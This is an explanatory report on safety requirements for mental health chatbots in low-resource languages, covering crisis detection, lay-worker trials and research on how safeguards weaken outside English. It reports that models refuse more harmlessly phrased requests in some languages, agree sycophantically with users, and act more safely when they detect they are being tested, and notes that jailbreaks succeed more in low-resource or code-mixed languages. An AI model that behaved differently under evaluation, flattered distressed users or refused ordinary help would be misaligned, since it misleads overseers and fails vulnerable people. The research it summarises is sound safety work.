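# Safety requirements for mental health chatbots in low-resource languages

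## Background: chatbots, low-resource languages and care by lay workers

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses, by text or voice, with people who want emotional support or help with a psychological problem. These programs tend to work best in English and a few other widely written languages. People who speak Luganda, Twi or Khasi use them too, often in places with hardly any psychologists or psychiatrists. Missing a sign of suicide risk matters more there because so little other help is available. Safety requirements are the conditions an organisation should meet before it offers a chatbot in one of these languages and for as long as the chatbot is running.

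### Kinds of chatbot

Much of the emotional support that people get from chatbots comes from general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which nobody designed to provide it. People use them for everything from homework to recipes, and also tell them about their grief or panic attacks. In *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) distinguish these assistants from purpose-built services such as Woebot and Wysa, whose makers designed them around particular models of therapy. An identifiable organisation offers each purpose-built service for mental health support. *How Nigerians are turning to AI for therapy* describes purpose-built services in Nigeria, including Chat Kemi and FriendnPal, which give free support to people who cannot afford a therapist.

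Chatbots also differ in how they produce their replies. A rule-based chatbot follows a fixed decision tree and sends only text that someone wrote in advance, so a clinician and a translator can read every sentence before any user does. However, a user who types something the tree does not provide for gets a poor answer or none. In a generative chatbot, a language model composes each reply on the spot, so nobody can read all the replies beforehand. It will also usually try to answer in whatever language the user writes, even if nobody has tested it in that language. General-purpose assistants are generative. Purpose-built services may be either kind, and some combine fixed text for risky moments with generated text for the rest.

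The evidence for rule-based chatbots is older and covers more places. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which digital programmes treated common mental health problems effectively, including in low- and middle-income countries. They also report that as many as 96% of users drop out of digital programmes when no person guides them. This dropout rate is the main argument for a guided chatbot, which adds scheduled contact with a trained person. Generative chatbots may hold people's attention better, and the first randomised trial of one built for therapy had promising results. But clinicians in that trial reviewed every message for safety, and Bockting and colleagues doubt that a service could do this at scale.

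### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training and testing AI, even if it has many speakers. Shona, the most widely spoken language of Zimbabwe, has around 14 million speakers, yet AI tools serve it very badly, according to an article in Stuff by researchers from Cambridge and Makerere University. A Ugandan woman they surveyed said of Luganda, her own language and the country's most common indigenous one, that AI "barely knows the spellings, grammar and how to interpret sentences". Her comment is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

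Low-resource languages differ in how much written text is available. Swahili is an official language in Tanzania and Kenya, with newspapers, broadcasters and schoolbooks, and developers can draw on far more Swahili than Twi. Millions of Ghanaians speak Twi, but English dominates government, secondary schooling and much of the press, so much Twi is never written down. Khasi, from the hills of Meghalaya in north-eastern India, has little more than a million speakers and even less written text than Twi. A developer who treats all three languages as equally low-resource will probably see how well a chatbot handles Swahili and overestimate how well it handles Khasi.

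Dialects complicate this further. Arabic has plenty of digital text, but much of it is in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, which people do not usually speak at home. A student in Amman writes to her friends in Levantine Arabic, which has its own everyday words and grammar and no settled spelling. Some people type it in Latin letters, with numerals for the sounds those letters lack. Testing a chatbot with sentences in standard Arabic reveals little about how it will respond to her messages.

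A mental health service also needs more than general text. If users send voice notes, the developer needs recordings with transcripts. Building or testing a crisis detector requires messages that competent speakers have read and labelled as risky or harmless. Even a language with many newspapers can have almost none of this data. Code-mixing and idioms of distress make the shortage worse. Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in the same message or conversation, is common in Kampala or Accra but rare in formal text. Idioms of distress are phrases or images that a community uses to express suffering, and they often have no clinical equivalent. Shona speakers talk of *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", where a psychiatrist might look for depression or anxiety.

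### The shortage of workers and the use of lay workers

WHO's *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), the latest count of the mental health workforce, is based on answers from health ministries. The median country has 13.5 specialised mental health workers for every 100,000 people. The median is 67.2 in high-income countries, 2.4 in lower-middle-income countries and 1.1 in low-income countries. By WHO region, it is 2.2 in Africa, 4.0 in South-East Asia (which for WHO includes India) and 4.7 in the Eastern Mediterranean, which includes most Arab countries. A typical low-income country has about one psychiatrist for every million people, and one specialised mental health worker for children and adolescents for every two million.

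These are medians across 132 countries, and WHO warns that ministries probably undercount private and charitable staff. They also don't show which languages the workers speak. If a country has eleven workers per million people and several dozen languages, some people may have no professional who understands their language. Remote care has not filled the gap. Only 26% of the African countries that replied had telehealth services in use, compared with 83% in Europe.

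Many health services respond with task-shifting, or task-sharing, in which trained and supervised non-specialists do work that specialists usually do. Some are nurses and other clinic staff. Others are lay workers, who have no professional mental health qualification and are trained to deliver one defined form of support, such as a short series of problem-solving talks that follows a manual. Their training is much shorter than a clinical degree, but it has to cover the support itself, the signs that a person needs more, and how to refer them. A specialist or an experienced counsellor supervises the work, reviews difficult cases and takes over those beyond the lay worker's remit. The Atlas gives some idea of how far task-sharing has spread among primary care staff: 90% of responding countries train them in mental health, mostly on the job, and in 82% specialists take part in the training and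 supervision. In low-income countries the shares are 79% and 68%. Training does not guarantee a service, though, since only 5% of low-income countries said that more than three quarters of their primary care centres offered psychological treatment. The Friendship Bench, whose lay counsellors began work in Zimbabwe, and STARS, a WHO chatbot that comes with calls from trained helpers, both grew out of task-sharing.

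Supervisors are scarce. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, but the conversations it passes on go to the same few specialists who already supervise nurses and lay workers.

### How many people turn to chatbots

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional or mental health support vary so much that no single figure deserves much trust. In early 2026, the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults in 18 countries, and 63% said they had asked AI tools about mental health (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*). The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, drawn from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that two thirds use AI for emotional support every month. *Use of AI for emotional support*, a 2026 study of seven Western countries, reports rates from 20% in France to 59% in Britain.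 *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates for AI users ranged from 3% to 70%, and the reviewers' own approximation was 27%. Part of the spread comes from the survey questions, because "emotional support" may mean a conversation about suicide or a complaint about a boss.

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) has the most careful sampling for poorer countries. Interviewers visited households in ten countries, including Jordan and Pakistan, and questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each. On average, 38% had used AI, and 11% of those had asked it for advice about things that worried them, or about 4% of children online. The share among AI users reached 21% in one country. These shares are far below those for adults, but the fieldwork ended in early 2025 and use has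 probably grown since. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health Advice* reports RAND research in the United States, where the share of adolescents and young adults who got advice from chatbots for sadness, anger or stress rose from about 13% to 19% within 2025.

Other surveys from Africa, South Asia and the Arab world mostly measure AI use of any kind.

- Kenya ranked first among the large economies in a survey of online adults who had used AI in the past month, ahead of the United Arab Emirates at 94%, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. The American figure was 71.5%.
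- In rural India, 55% of 3,005 young people in Head Held High's *Insights into Bharats AI Generation* (2026) used AI almost daily.
- About two thirds of the 1,864 mostly urban and educated young people in Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it every day. Most of the countries with the largest samples were in Africa and South Asia.
- At one university in the Emirates, 69% of 298 health-sciences students had used an AI chatbot, and those with more severe depression and anxiety were likelier to have done so. *New Horizons in Higher Education* reads this as a sign that distressed students look for help, which is plausible, though a survey at a single moment cannot show what caused what.

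So AI use is well established in places where professional care is scarce, and some of that use is for emotional reasons. These figures count people by country, so they don't show how much of the use is in Luganda or Urdu and how much is in English.

### Crises, detectors and false alarms

A small share of these conversations involve danger. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) defines a mental health crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or raised risk that may need urgent help. It sorts crises into six types: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. A person can be in crisis without having a diagnosis, or have long-standing depression without being in immediate danger. Although the share of such conversations is small, they involve many people. Refoua and colleagues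 cite platform data that put the number of users who turn to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts at more than a million a week.

Crisis detection means recognising that a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or other serious harm. Two measures of a detector's performance are sensitivity, the share of real crises that it flags, and specificity, the share of non-crisis conversations that it leaves unflagged. A false alarm is a non-crisis conversation that it flags.

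Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations in a week and 20 of them are real crises. With a sensitivity of 90%, the detector flags 18 crises and misses 2. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 49 of the other 980 conversations. Staff then have 67 alerts to read, and only about one in four is a real crisis, although both percentages sound high. Suppose that in a second language sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity to 85%. The detector then misses 8 crises instead of 2 and raises 147 false alarms. At ten minutes per alert, staff spend more than 26 hours a week reading alerts, up from about 11.

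The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. The same arithmetic is why a result from English cannot replace local validation. Local validation is a test with speakers of the language in the place of use, against a trusted local standard such as an interview by a clinician who speaks the language.

### The path of one message

A student in Kampala opens a purpose-built mental health chatbot late one evening. She types, in Luganda mixed with some English, that she is tired of being a load on her family and that soon they will be able to put it down.

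If a Luganda speaker mixes languages and spells words as she says them, the software may mistake her message for another language. If she sends a voice note, a speech recogniser trained on little Luganda might transcribe it incorrectly. She might also give up and switch to English, and say less than she meant to.

The service then checks whether the message suggests a crisis. It may search for keywords, run a classifier trained on labelled messages, or prompt a language model. Some services translate the message into English first. Her sentence contains no word for death or suicide, and a literal translation may seem to be about luggage. Indirect messages like hers are hard to detect even without a language barrier. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five language models on 2,046 messages and found that several handled explicit disclosures reliably, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous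 signs of risk poorly. Newer models perform better than those five, some of which were small, but an idiom of distress is almost by definition an indirect sign.

If the detector flags the message, the service may then send her a prewritten crisis text. Otherwise, the conversation continues as if she had said nothing serious. Even when the detector is right, the crisis text may fail to help her because it is in English, is in Luganda as stiff as an official notice, or uses a word for suicide that implies blame.

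Escalation means passing a conversation judged risky to a person who can act on it. That person has to understand what the user wrote. If the user writes in Luganda and nobody on duty reads it, the reviewer will rely on machine translation, quite possibly the same translation that made the detector miss the danger, and may close the alert as a false alarm. Most general-purpose assistants have no local reviewer and simply suggest that the user seek help elsewhere.

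Finally, a referral pathway is the agreed route from the chatbot to a named service that can receive the user. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, American specialists on a panel in January 2026 thought ChatGPT and Gemini were good at pointing people to resources but unfit to handle a crisis themselves. Their view of referral assumes that those resources exist. The student in Kampala needs a Ugandan number she can afford to call, and someone has to answer at that hour in a language she can use when she is desperate. Nation's *Stressed Kenyans turn to ChatGPT instead of therapists* describes a young man, Victor, who wrote to ChatGPT in a dark moment. He remembers that it "shared some contacts", though he could no longer find the message, and he rated its support at 40 per cent.

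## How safety weakens outside English

The student in Kampala may get a worse reply in Luganda than in English for several separate reasons, and a developer can fix one without fixing the others.

### Where the losses come from

Language models learn mostly from internet text, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that English often makes up more than 90% of their training data. The text that does exist in low-resource languages is often poorly suited to training mental health chatbots. For Indian languages, it comes from sources such as Wikipedia and online news, according to *Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), and people seldom write about their feelings there. A model may therefore have been trained on plenty of Hindi but very little written by people in despair.

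Developers then train the model to behave well. People or other models compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely, such as a refusal rather than instructions for self-harm. Most of these comparisons are in English, and what the model learns from them carries over only partly to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, names the shortage of preference data in those languages as one of the main causes. It also warns that adapting a model to a new language can weaken its existing safeguards, even when the new training text is entirely harmless. A charity that trains an open model on Luganda conversations would therefore have to repeat its English safety tests as well as test the model in Luganda.

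The way models split words adds to the problem. A tokenizer cuts text into fragments, or tokens, from a fixed list. The list reflects the text that the developer had, so common English words mostly stay whole, while a word in Amharic or Khmer may be split into many pieces with no meaning of their own. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word fertility. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen behaved worse in languages with high fertility. But those languages also have the least training text, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

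Inconsistent spelling makes the fragments even less predictable. Many speakers of Hindi or Kannada type in Roman letters, which have no agreed spelling for these languages. In the phrases that Shivaprakash and colleagues collected, the Hindi word for "very" appears as *bahut*, *bahot* and *bohat*. A Hindi speaker hardly notices the difference, but a tokenizer may split each spelling differently, and the model has to learn separately that they mean the same thing.

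Lemofouet and colleagues report that mixing languages in a prompt also weakens safeguards, and that deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed more often in low-resource languages. A distressed user who writes the way she talks sends messages with the same features, even though she isn't trying to get round anything. Training on local data can partly fix this. The review describes a content filter for Singapore that was trained on the local mixture of English and other languages and outperformed commercial filters.

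Transcribing voice notes introduces errors before the chatbot receives any text. In Swahili, *nataka kufa* means "I want to die" and *sitaki kufa* means "I don't want to die". The verbs differ in their first syllable and last vowel. A speech recogniser that gets those sounds wrong reverses the meaning, and the chatbot then works from a fluent transcript with no sign of the error.

Translating everything into English first avoids some of these problems, but Shivaprakash and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine translation flattened the emotion in a text and sometimes changed it. Even so, in a study of toxic language covered by Lemofouet and colleagues, translating a message into English and then classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Much depends on the translator, as the mood phrases discussed below show.

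### The refusal signal in four African languages

Most safety tests judge a model by its replies. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether the internal signal that leads models to refuse in English also appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

The LoDNA dataset adapts an existing English collection of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers of each language corrected a Google Translate version of each request, then rewrote the request as someone in their own community might put it. The dataset therefore has a literal and a localised form of each harmful request.

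As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that harmful and harmless requests land in different regions of that space. The refusal direction is the direction from the average point for harmless English prompts to the average point for harmful ones. Roughly speaking, moving a prompt's point in this direction takes the model from answering to refusing.

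Call this English step *e*. For Twi, let *t* be the step from the average harmless Twi prompt to the average harmful Twi prompt. The retained component is the share of the English step that the Twi step reproduces:

retained component = (*t* · *e*) ÷ (*e* · *e*) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with *e* = (10, 0) and *t* = (1, 6). Then *t* · *e* is 10 and *e* · *e* is 100, so the retained component is 10%. The harmful Twi prompts in this example differ from the harmless ones by a fair distance, but nearly all of the difference lies in a direction unrelated to refusing. A negative value means that harmful prompts lie further from the refusal region than harmless ones do.

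For the literal translations, Oppong and colleagues obtained these values at layer 16, near the middle of the models:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are below zero. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Swahili has more digital text than Twi, which may help explain this, but Llama's training probably matters too, because the Swahili values are negative in the other two models.

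The localised requests gave similar results to the literal ones. Within each language, the two forms produced steps in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harmful content but fail to connect it to refusal. That may be right, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both steps start from the same average of harmless prompts, which alone makes them point in similar directions.

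The table also lacks a well-resourced language such as French, so it is hard to judge how low 5% is. Oppong and colleagues cite other researchers who found the refusal direction to be universal across languages that had received safety training. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable comparison language exists for open models of this size, 7 to 8 billion parameters, because developers do not specifically align them for African languages. Their results may not hold for larger models, but they are relevant to cheap services, since an organisation with little money or poor connectivity is likely to run a model of about this size on its own hardware.

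The study provides much less evidence about the models' replies. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent, and the average was about 1%. This measure misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language. It also matches the internal measurements poorly. Averaged over the models, the probability was highest in Hausa, at about 3.6%, compared with 0.2% in Swahili, even though Hausa's retained component was close to zero. A service could not use the retained component to predict which language is safe.

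Native speakers also read a selection of replies and found several kinds of failure. Mistral answered one harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it failed to refuse even though it could write the language well. Qwen 2.5 drifted from Twi into French, Wolof or Yoruba. AfriqueQwen, a version for African languages, inserted Bible verses into its Twi, perhaps because scripture makes up much of the Twi text available online. In Amharic, several models produced broken script. Oppong and colleagues think the tokenizer also distorted their internal measurements, because it splits Amharic into very small pieces.

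All of this evidence concerns harmful requests. A person who says she is a burden to her family has not requested anything, and a flat refusal would be a poor reply. LoDNA shows that one safety behaviour learned in English is barely detectable inside small models in other languages, but this does not establish whether concern for a distressed user carries over any better.

### Mood phrases in eleven Indian languages

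A study by Shivaprakash and colleagues, most of whom work at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS), deals more directly with mental health. They collected 247 phrases that people might use to answer a psychiatrist who asks how their mood has been for the past two weeks. The phrases were in eleven languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Khasi and Indian English, and each described one of four moods: depression, a normal mood, euphoric mania, or dysphoric mania, in which a person is agitated and irritable. Mental health professionals contributed most of the phrases, writing what their patients typically say.

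The researchers turned each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into four groups. If the embeddings captured mood, the groups should match the four moods. A composite score measured the match, where 0 meant no better than chance and 1 meant a perfect match.

| Form of the phrases | Embedding model | Score |
|---|---|---|
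| Native script | IndicBERT | 0.002 |
| Roman letters | gemini-001 | 0.003 |
| English, by the Indian model Sarvam-M | gemini-001 | 0.107 |
| English, by Sarvam's translation service | gemini-001 | 0.114 |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | gemini-001 | 0.601 |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | gemini-001 | 0.616 |
| The psychiatrists' English, turned into Chinese by Qwen | Qwen-3-embedding-8b | 0.671 |

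The method assigned 31% of phrases in native script to the correct mood. Labelling every phrase "depression" would have done about as well, since 75 of the 247 phrases belong to that category. Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot meaningfully represent mood in Indian languages.

At least part of the near-zero score has a simpler explanation. The algorithm divides the phrases by their sharpest difference, which in a set of eleven languages is likely to be language. The numerical representations of a cheerful and a miserable sentence in Kannada may be more alike than those of two miserable sentences in Kannada and Bengali. The 23 examples in the study's supplement fit this explanation. In native script, every Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam phrase received the label "normal mood" and every other phrase received "depression", whatever its real mood. Once all the phrases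 are in English, the algorithm can no longer divide them by language and may divide them by mood instead. Sorting the 66 Hindi phrases on their own would have been a fairer test, but all the reported scores pool the languages.

Software produced the native-script text from phrases that people had typed in Roman letters, and it made mistakes no Hindi speaker would make. *Mann*, "mind", often became the word for honour. In one phrase the software mistook *aise*, "like this", for an abbreviation and spelled it out letter by letter. These errors do not affect the Roman versions, which scored just as badly, but the 0.002 does not measure how models handle properly written Hindi.

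The comparison between translators is more convincing because all the phrases are in English and the embedding model stays the same. Sarvam's two systems scored around 0.11, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.60, almost level with the psychiatrists. The researchers had told both Gemini and Sarvam-M to preserve the emotional content, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference. A service that translates messages before checking them for risk could lose most of the emotional information or keep nearly all of it, depending on which translator it uses. The Chinese result is weaker evidence because it came from a different embedding model, and the researchers report no score for that model on the English text. The model may therefore explain the result, rather than the language.

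None of these scores measures a chatbot's replies. Embeddings matter for tools that sort or search messages, including some suicide-risk classifiers, while a chatbot composes its answer from the message itself. Gemini's translations are good evidence that a strong generative model can understand such phrases, since it could hardly have conveyed the mood in English without recognizing it. But many of the phrases were quite plain, such as *mood kharaab hai* ("my mood is bad"), and idioms of distress would be harder.

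### Inconsistent replies and easy agreement

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran the widest safety test of model replies in Indian languages, *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 prompts in English about matters such as caste, religion, politics and health, a quarter of them harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, and ten models answered every version. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Human annotators checked 3,000 of the labels and agreed with GPT-4o reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

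About half the replies were safe and 18.7% were unsafe. The unsafe share varied widely by model, from 1% for Grok-3 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and nearly half for the small models Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B. For most deployers, the choice of model probably matters more than anything else in these results.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri stress that a model's replies to a given prompt got the same label in all 12 languages in only 12.8% of cases. That standard is very strict. If each version independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only 14% of the time. Their separate consistency rate for each model, which ranges from 58% for Mistral to 85% for Grok-3, gives a better idea of what a user would notice. The models tended to do well in Hindi and Marathi, but refused more often and gave more muddled answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

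Refusals can also do harm. Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. IndicSafe has no conversations about distress, but a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions that often would surely turn away some people who only wanted to say they were lonely. An assessor who counted only unsafe replies would score those refusals as safe.

Another failure is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. This is dangerous when a user insists that nobody would miss him. Shah and colleagues measured sycophancy in six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages and 33 topics. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined. They then recorded which reply the model assigned the higher probability, averaged per token because the replies differed in length. The models did not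 generate replies of their own.

They sorted the languages into three groups: 19 well-resourced ones, 14 with less data, including Hindi and Tamil, and 5 that developers' training hardly covers at all, such as Khmer and Lao. The agreeing reply won this often:

| Model | Well-resourced | Less data | Hardly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
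| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models did worst in the languages with hardly any coverage. The increase in agreement was about as large for dangerous topics, such as drugs and illegal acts, as for harmless ones. However, a model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so a rate of 53% or 57% may reflect incomprehension more than sycophancy. That explanation works less well for dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, where several models agreed more than 70% of the time. The cause makes little difference to a user, but a developer needs to know it, because a model that cannot understand Khmer needs more training in the language, and training it to disagree politely would not help much.

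The last two rows are the most encouraging. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers put particular effort into other languages, did as well in the middle group as in the well-resourced one. Shah and colleagues credit tokenizers designed for Indian scripts and call this causal evidence, but that claim is too strong. Garg and colleagues describe Sarvam-M as an existing Mistral model with further training for Indian languages. Such training usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, and the training alone could explain the improvement. Under either explanation, developers can close this gap for the languages they work on, though Sarvam-M's 56.8% in the last column shows that this work did little for other languages.

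### Whether the strongest models have closed the gap

Nearly all the models in these studies are small or more than a year old. Newer models have improved in general ability. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-4o, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap between English and several African languages in reading and reasoning. In one of the card's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 6.1 in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 and 42.7. The gap shrank from 74 points to 51, which is still very large. Those models are now old, and today's are far more capable.

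Evidence about safety by language is much harder to find in the developers' recent documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that "output quality varies by language". It reports two multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, under capabilities and discusses suicide and self-harm in a different chapter. A model that answers exam questions well in Telugu may still fail to recognise a suicidal message in Telugu. Anthropic's (2026) published summaries of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give no results by language. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from real use, but this comparison is between models rather than languages. Several governments have run a joint testing exercise in multiple languages, which may eventually push developers to publish more.

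The safety gap has probably narrowed for widely spoken languages such as Hindi, but nobody should assume the same for Twi or Khasi. The stronger models in IndicSafe gave few unsafe replies in any of its 12 languages. Garg and colleagues tested four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters in October 2026. Their figures imply that the models refused harmful requests only about 4 percentage points less often in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada than in English. One of the models, Gemma 3 27B, refused more than 90% of harmful requests in both Telugu and Kannada.

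These results came from tests, though, and Garg and colleagues' main finding is that models behave better when they have signs that they are being tested. Telling the model that it was taking part in a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which eliminated the difference between them. It also raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

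## Choosing how much the chatbot does and how much people do

No one can guarantee that a language model will reply safely in Twi or Khasi, but a deployer can decide how much the service relies on the model's replies. This decision comes before any work on translation or crisis detection. It determines which sentences can reach users, who reads users' messages and how many staff the service needs.

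### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, a lay worker talks with the client and uses the software as an aid. The software might score a questionnaire, show the next step in the manual or draft notes for the supervisor. If it misreads an idiom of distress, a worker who grew up with the idiom will probably notice. But each hour of support still takes an hour of a worker's time, so the service can grow only as fast as it recruits and supervises people.

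A guided chatbot needs less of a helper's time, because the software delivers the lessons and the helper phones only to encourage the user and answer questions in the user's language. The helper may also hear something in the user's voice that no detector would have flagged. Between calls, however, the user has only the software.

An unguided rule-based chatbot doesn't need the calls, so each additional user costs almost nothing. Even if clinicians have approved all its text, the chatbot can send it at the wrong moment, for example by offering a cheerful breathing exercise to a man who has just typed a goodbye to his children. Developers can prevent this by replacing typed messages with buttons, but then he can't describe what is wrong.

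An unguided generative chatbot can respond at any hour to whatever the user writes. It is also the quickest kind to launch in a new language because nobody has to write or translate a script, which makes it tempting to skip testing too.

### Trials of lay workers

Much of the confidence in lay workers comes from the Friendship Bench in Harare. *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) describes the design of its main trial. The counsellors were women who already worked for the city as health promoters, with an average age of 58 and eight years of schooling. They offered each client six sessions, most 30 to 45 minutes long, on a bench outside a clinic. The client listed her problems, chose one and worked out a specific step to take before the next session. The manual included a warning against telling clients what to do. A psychologist or senior colleague supervised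 the counsellors in weekly groups, and counsellors could phone for help during a session.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 clinics to offer either the Friendship Bench or usual care with some added information and support. The 573 participants had all reported at least nine of the 14 symptoms on the Shona Symptom Questionnaire, which Zimbabwean researchers developed to screen for depression and anxiety. Six months later, the differences between the groups were very large for a short talking treatment. The Friendship Bench group had an average of 3.8 symptoms and the comparison group had 8.9. About 14% of the Friendship Bench group had symptoms of depression, against 50% of the comparison group.

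Later results were more modest. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions*, a review of therapies that non-specialists can deliver, lists a second trial of the Friendship Bench. In this trial, lay workers offered it to Zimbabweans with HIV. Although 88% of clients attended all six sessions, the benefit was only about 1.6 symptoms at six and nine months, and it had disappeared by twelve months.

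The trial of a youth version is harder to interpret. *A cluster-randomized trial of interventions for adolescent mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Beji-Chauke, Simms and colleagues, 2025) compared psychology students, called "buddies" in the programme, with the usual older counsellors for clients aged 16 to 19. Slightly more clients accepted counselling from the students (97% against 86%), and a smaller share still had high symptom scores at follow-up (36% against 48%), but chance could explain both differences. Cholera and COVID-19 disrupted the work, and the researchers lost touch with about half of the participants. The student version also cost more than twice as much, partly because the students needed more support from psychologists and other staff.

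The trial doesn't show whether the Friendship Bench helps teenagers, because both groups received it. But it does show that the choice of helper matters. Teenagers said they could discuss sex and relationships with the students but would hide such problems from the older women, while the students felt less able to help with bereavement. Anyone hiring callers for a guided chatbot faces the same choice of helper.

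In the Healthy Activity Program, counsellors from the community treat people with fairly severe depression. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* reports that patients in India attended a median of six sessions and that after a year their depression was still better than the comparison group's, but their suicidal behaviour and ability to function were not. The trial was probably too small to detect a change in suicidal behaviour, which is rare, but people running a service that can reduce depression should not assume that it also prevents suicide. In Nepal, where patients attended 3.8 sessions on average, both depression and functioning improved.

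SMART Mental Health, a trial in rural India with 9,928 participants, tested something closer to software that assists a worker. Community health workers used tablets to screen villagers and follow up with them, and a decision-support program guided the primary care doctors who treated them. The program referred people who showed signs of suicide risk to a doctor, and the trial did not exclude them. Remission reached 74.7% in the intervention group and 50.6% in the comparison group, or roughly one additional remission for every four people.

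In the comparison group, 50.6% recovered without the programme. If a chatbot company with no comparison group reports that half its users feel better after some months, it may be reporting the same natural recovery.

### STARS, a guided chatbot in Jordan

WHO developed STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress) for countries such as Jordan, which has about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people and one psychologist per million. *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* (de Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that WHO made the chatbot rule-based because those built on language models were very new at the time and the developers wanted to know in advance what theirs would send. They adapted the text for Jordan with local young people and named the chatbot Salam.

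*Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress* (Akhtar, de Graaff and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's ten lessons, which last 20 to 25 minutes each. Users take about two a week. After an introduction and a lesson on emotions, they learn slow breathing, ways to become active again, problem-solving and how to challenge harsh thoughts about themselves. The last lesson helps them prepare for setbacks. Salam sends short messages, and users mostly answer by pressing buttons with prewritten replies or emojis. They can write freely in only a few places, for instance to set a goal that isn't on the list.

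An e-helper, a non-specialist with five days of training, phones each user five times for about 15 minutes per call and follows a manual for every call. Each user gets about 75 minutes of conversation, compared with three to four and a half hours on the Friendship Bench. A service with 1,000 users would need about 1,250 hours of calls instead of 3,000 hours or more of sessions. Supervision, missed calls and reading what users write would add to the 1,250 hours.

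Several precautions are built around these calls:

- E-helpers read everything that users type in the free-text fields each day and look for suicidal thoughts or harmful goals.
- Users answer two questions about depression in every other lesson, so that the team can see whether someone is getting worse.
- A clinical supervisor meets the e-helpers every week and listens to 5% of the calls.
- Because relatives often share a phone, users have to log in each time, and they choose a code word so that the e-helper can tell who has picked up.

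Checking messages once a day suits a programme in which people mostly press buttons. It would not be enough for a service that invites people to write about their troubles late at night, because a message sent just after the check could go unread for most of a day.

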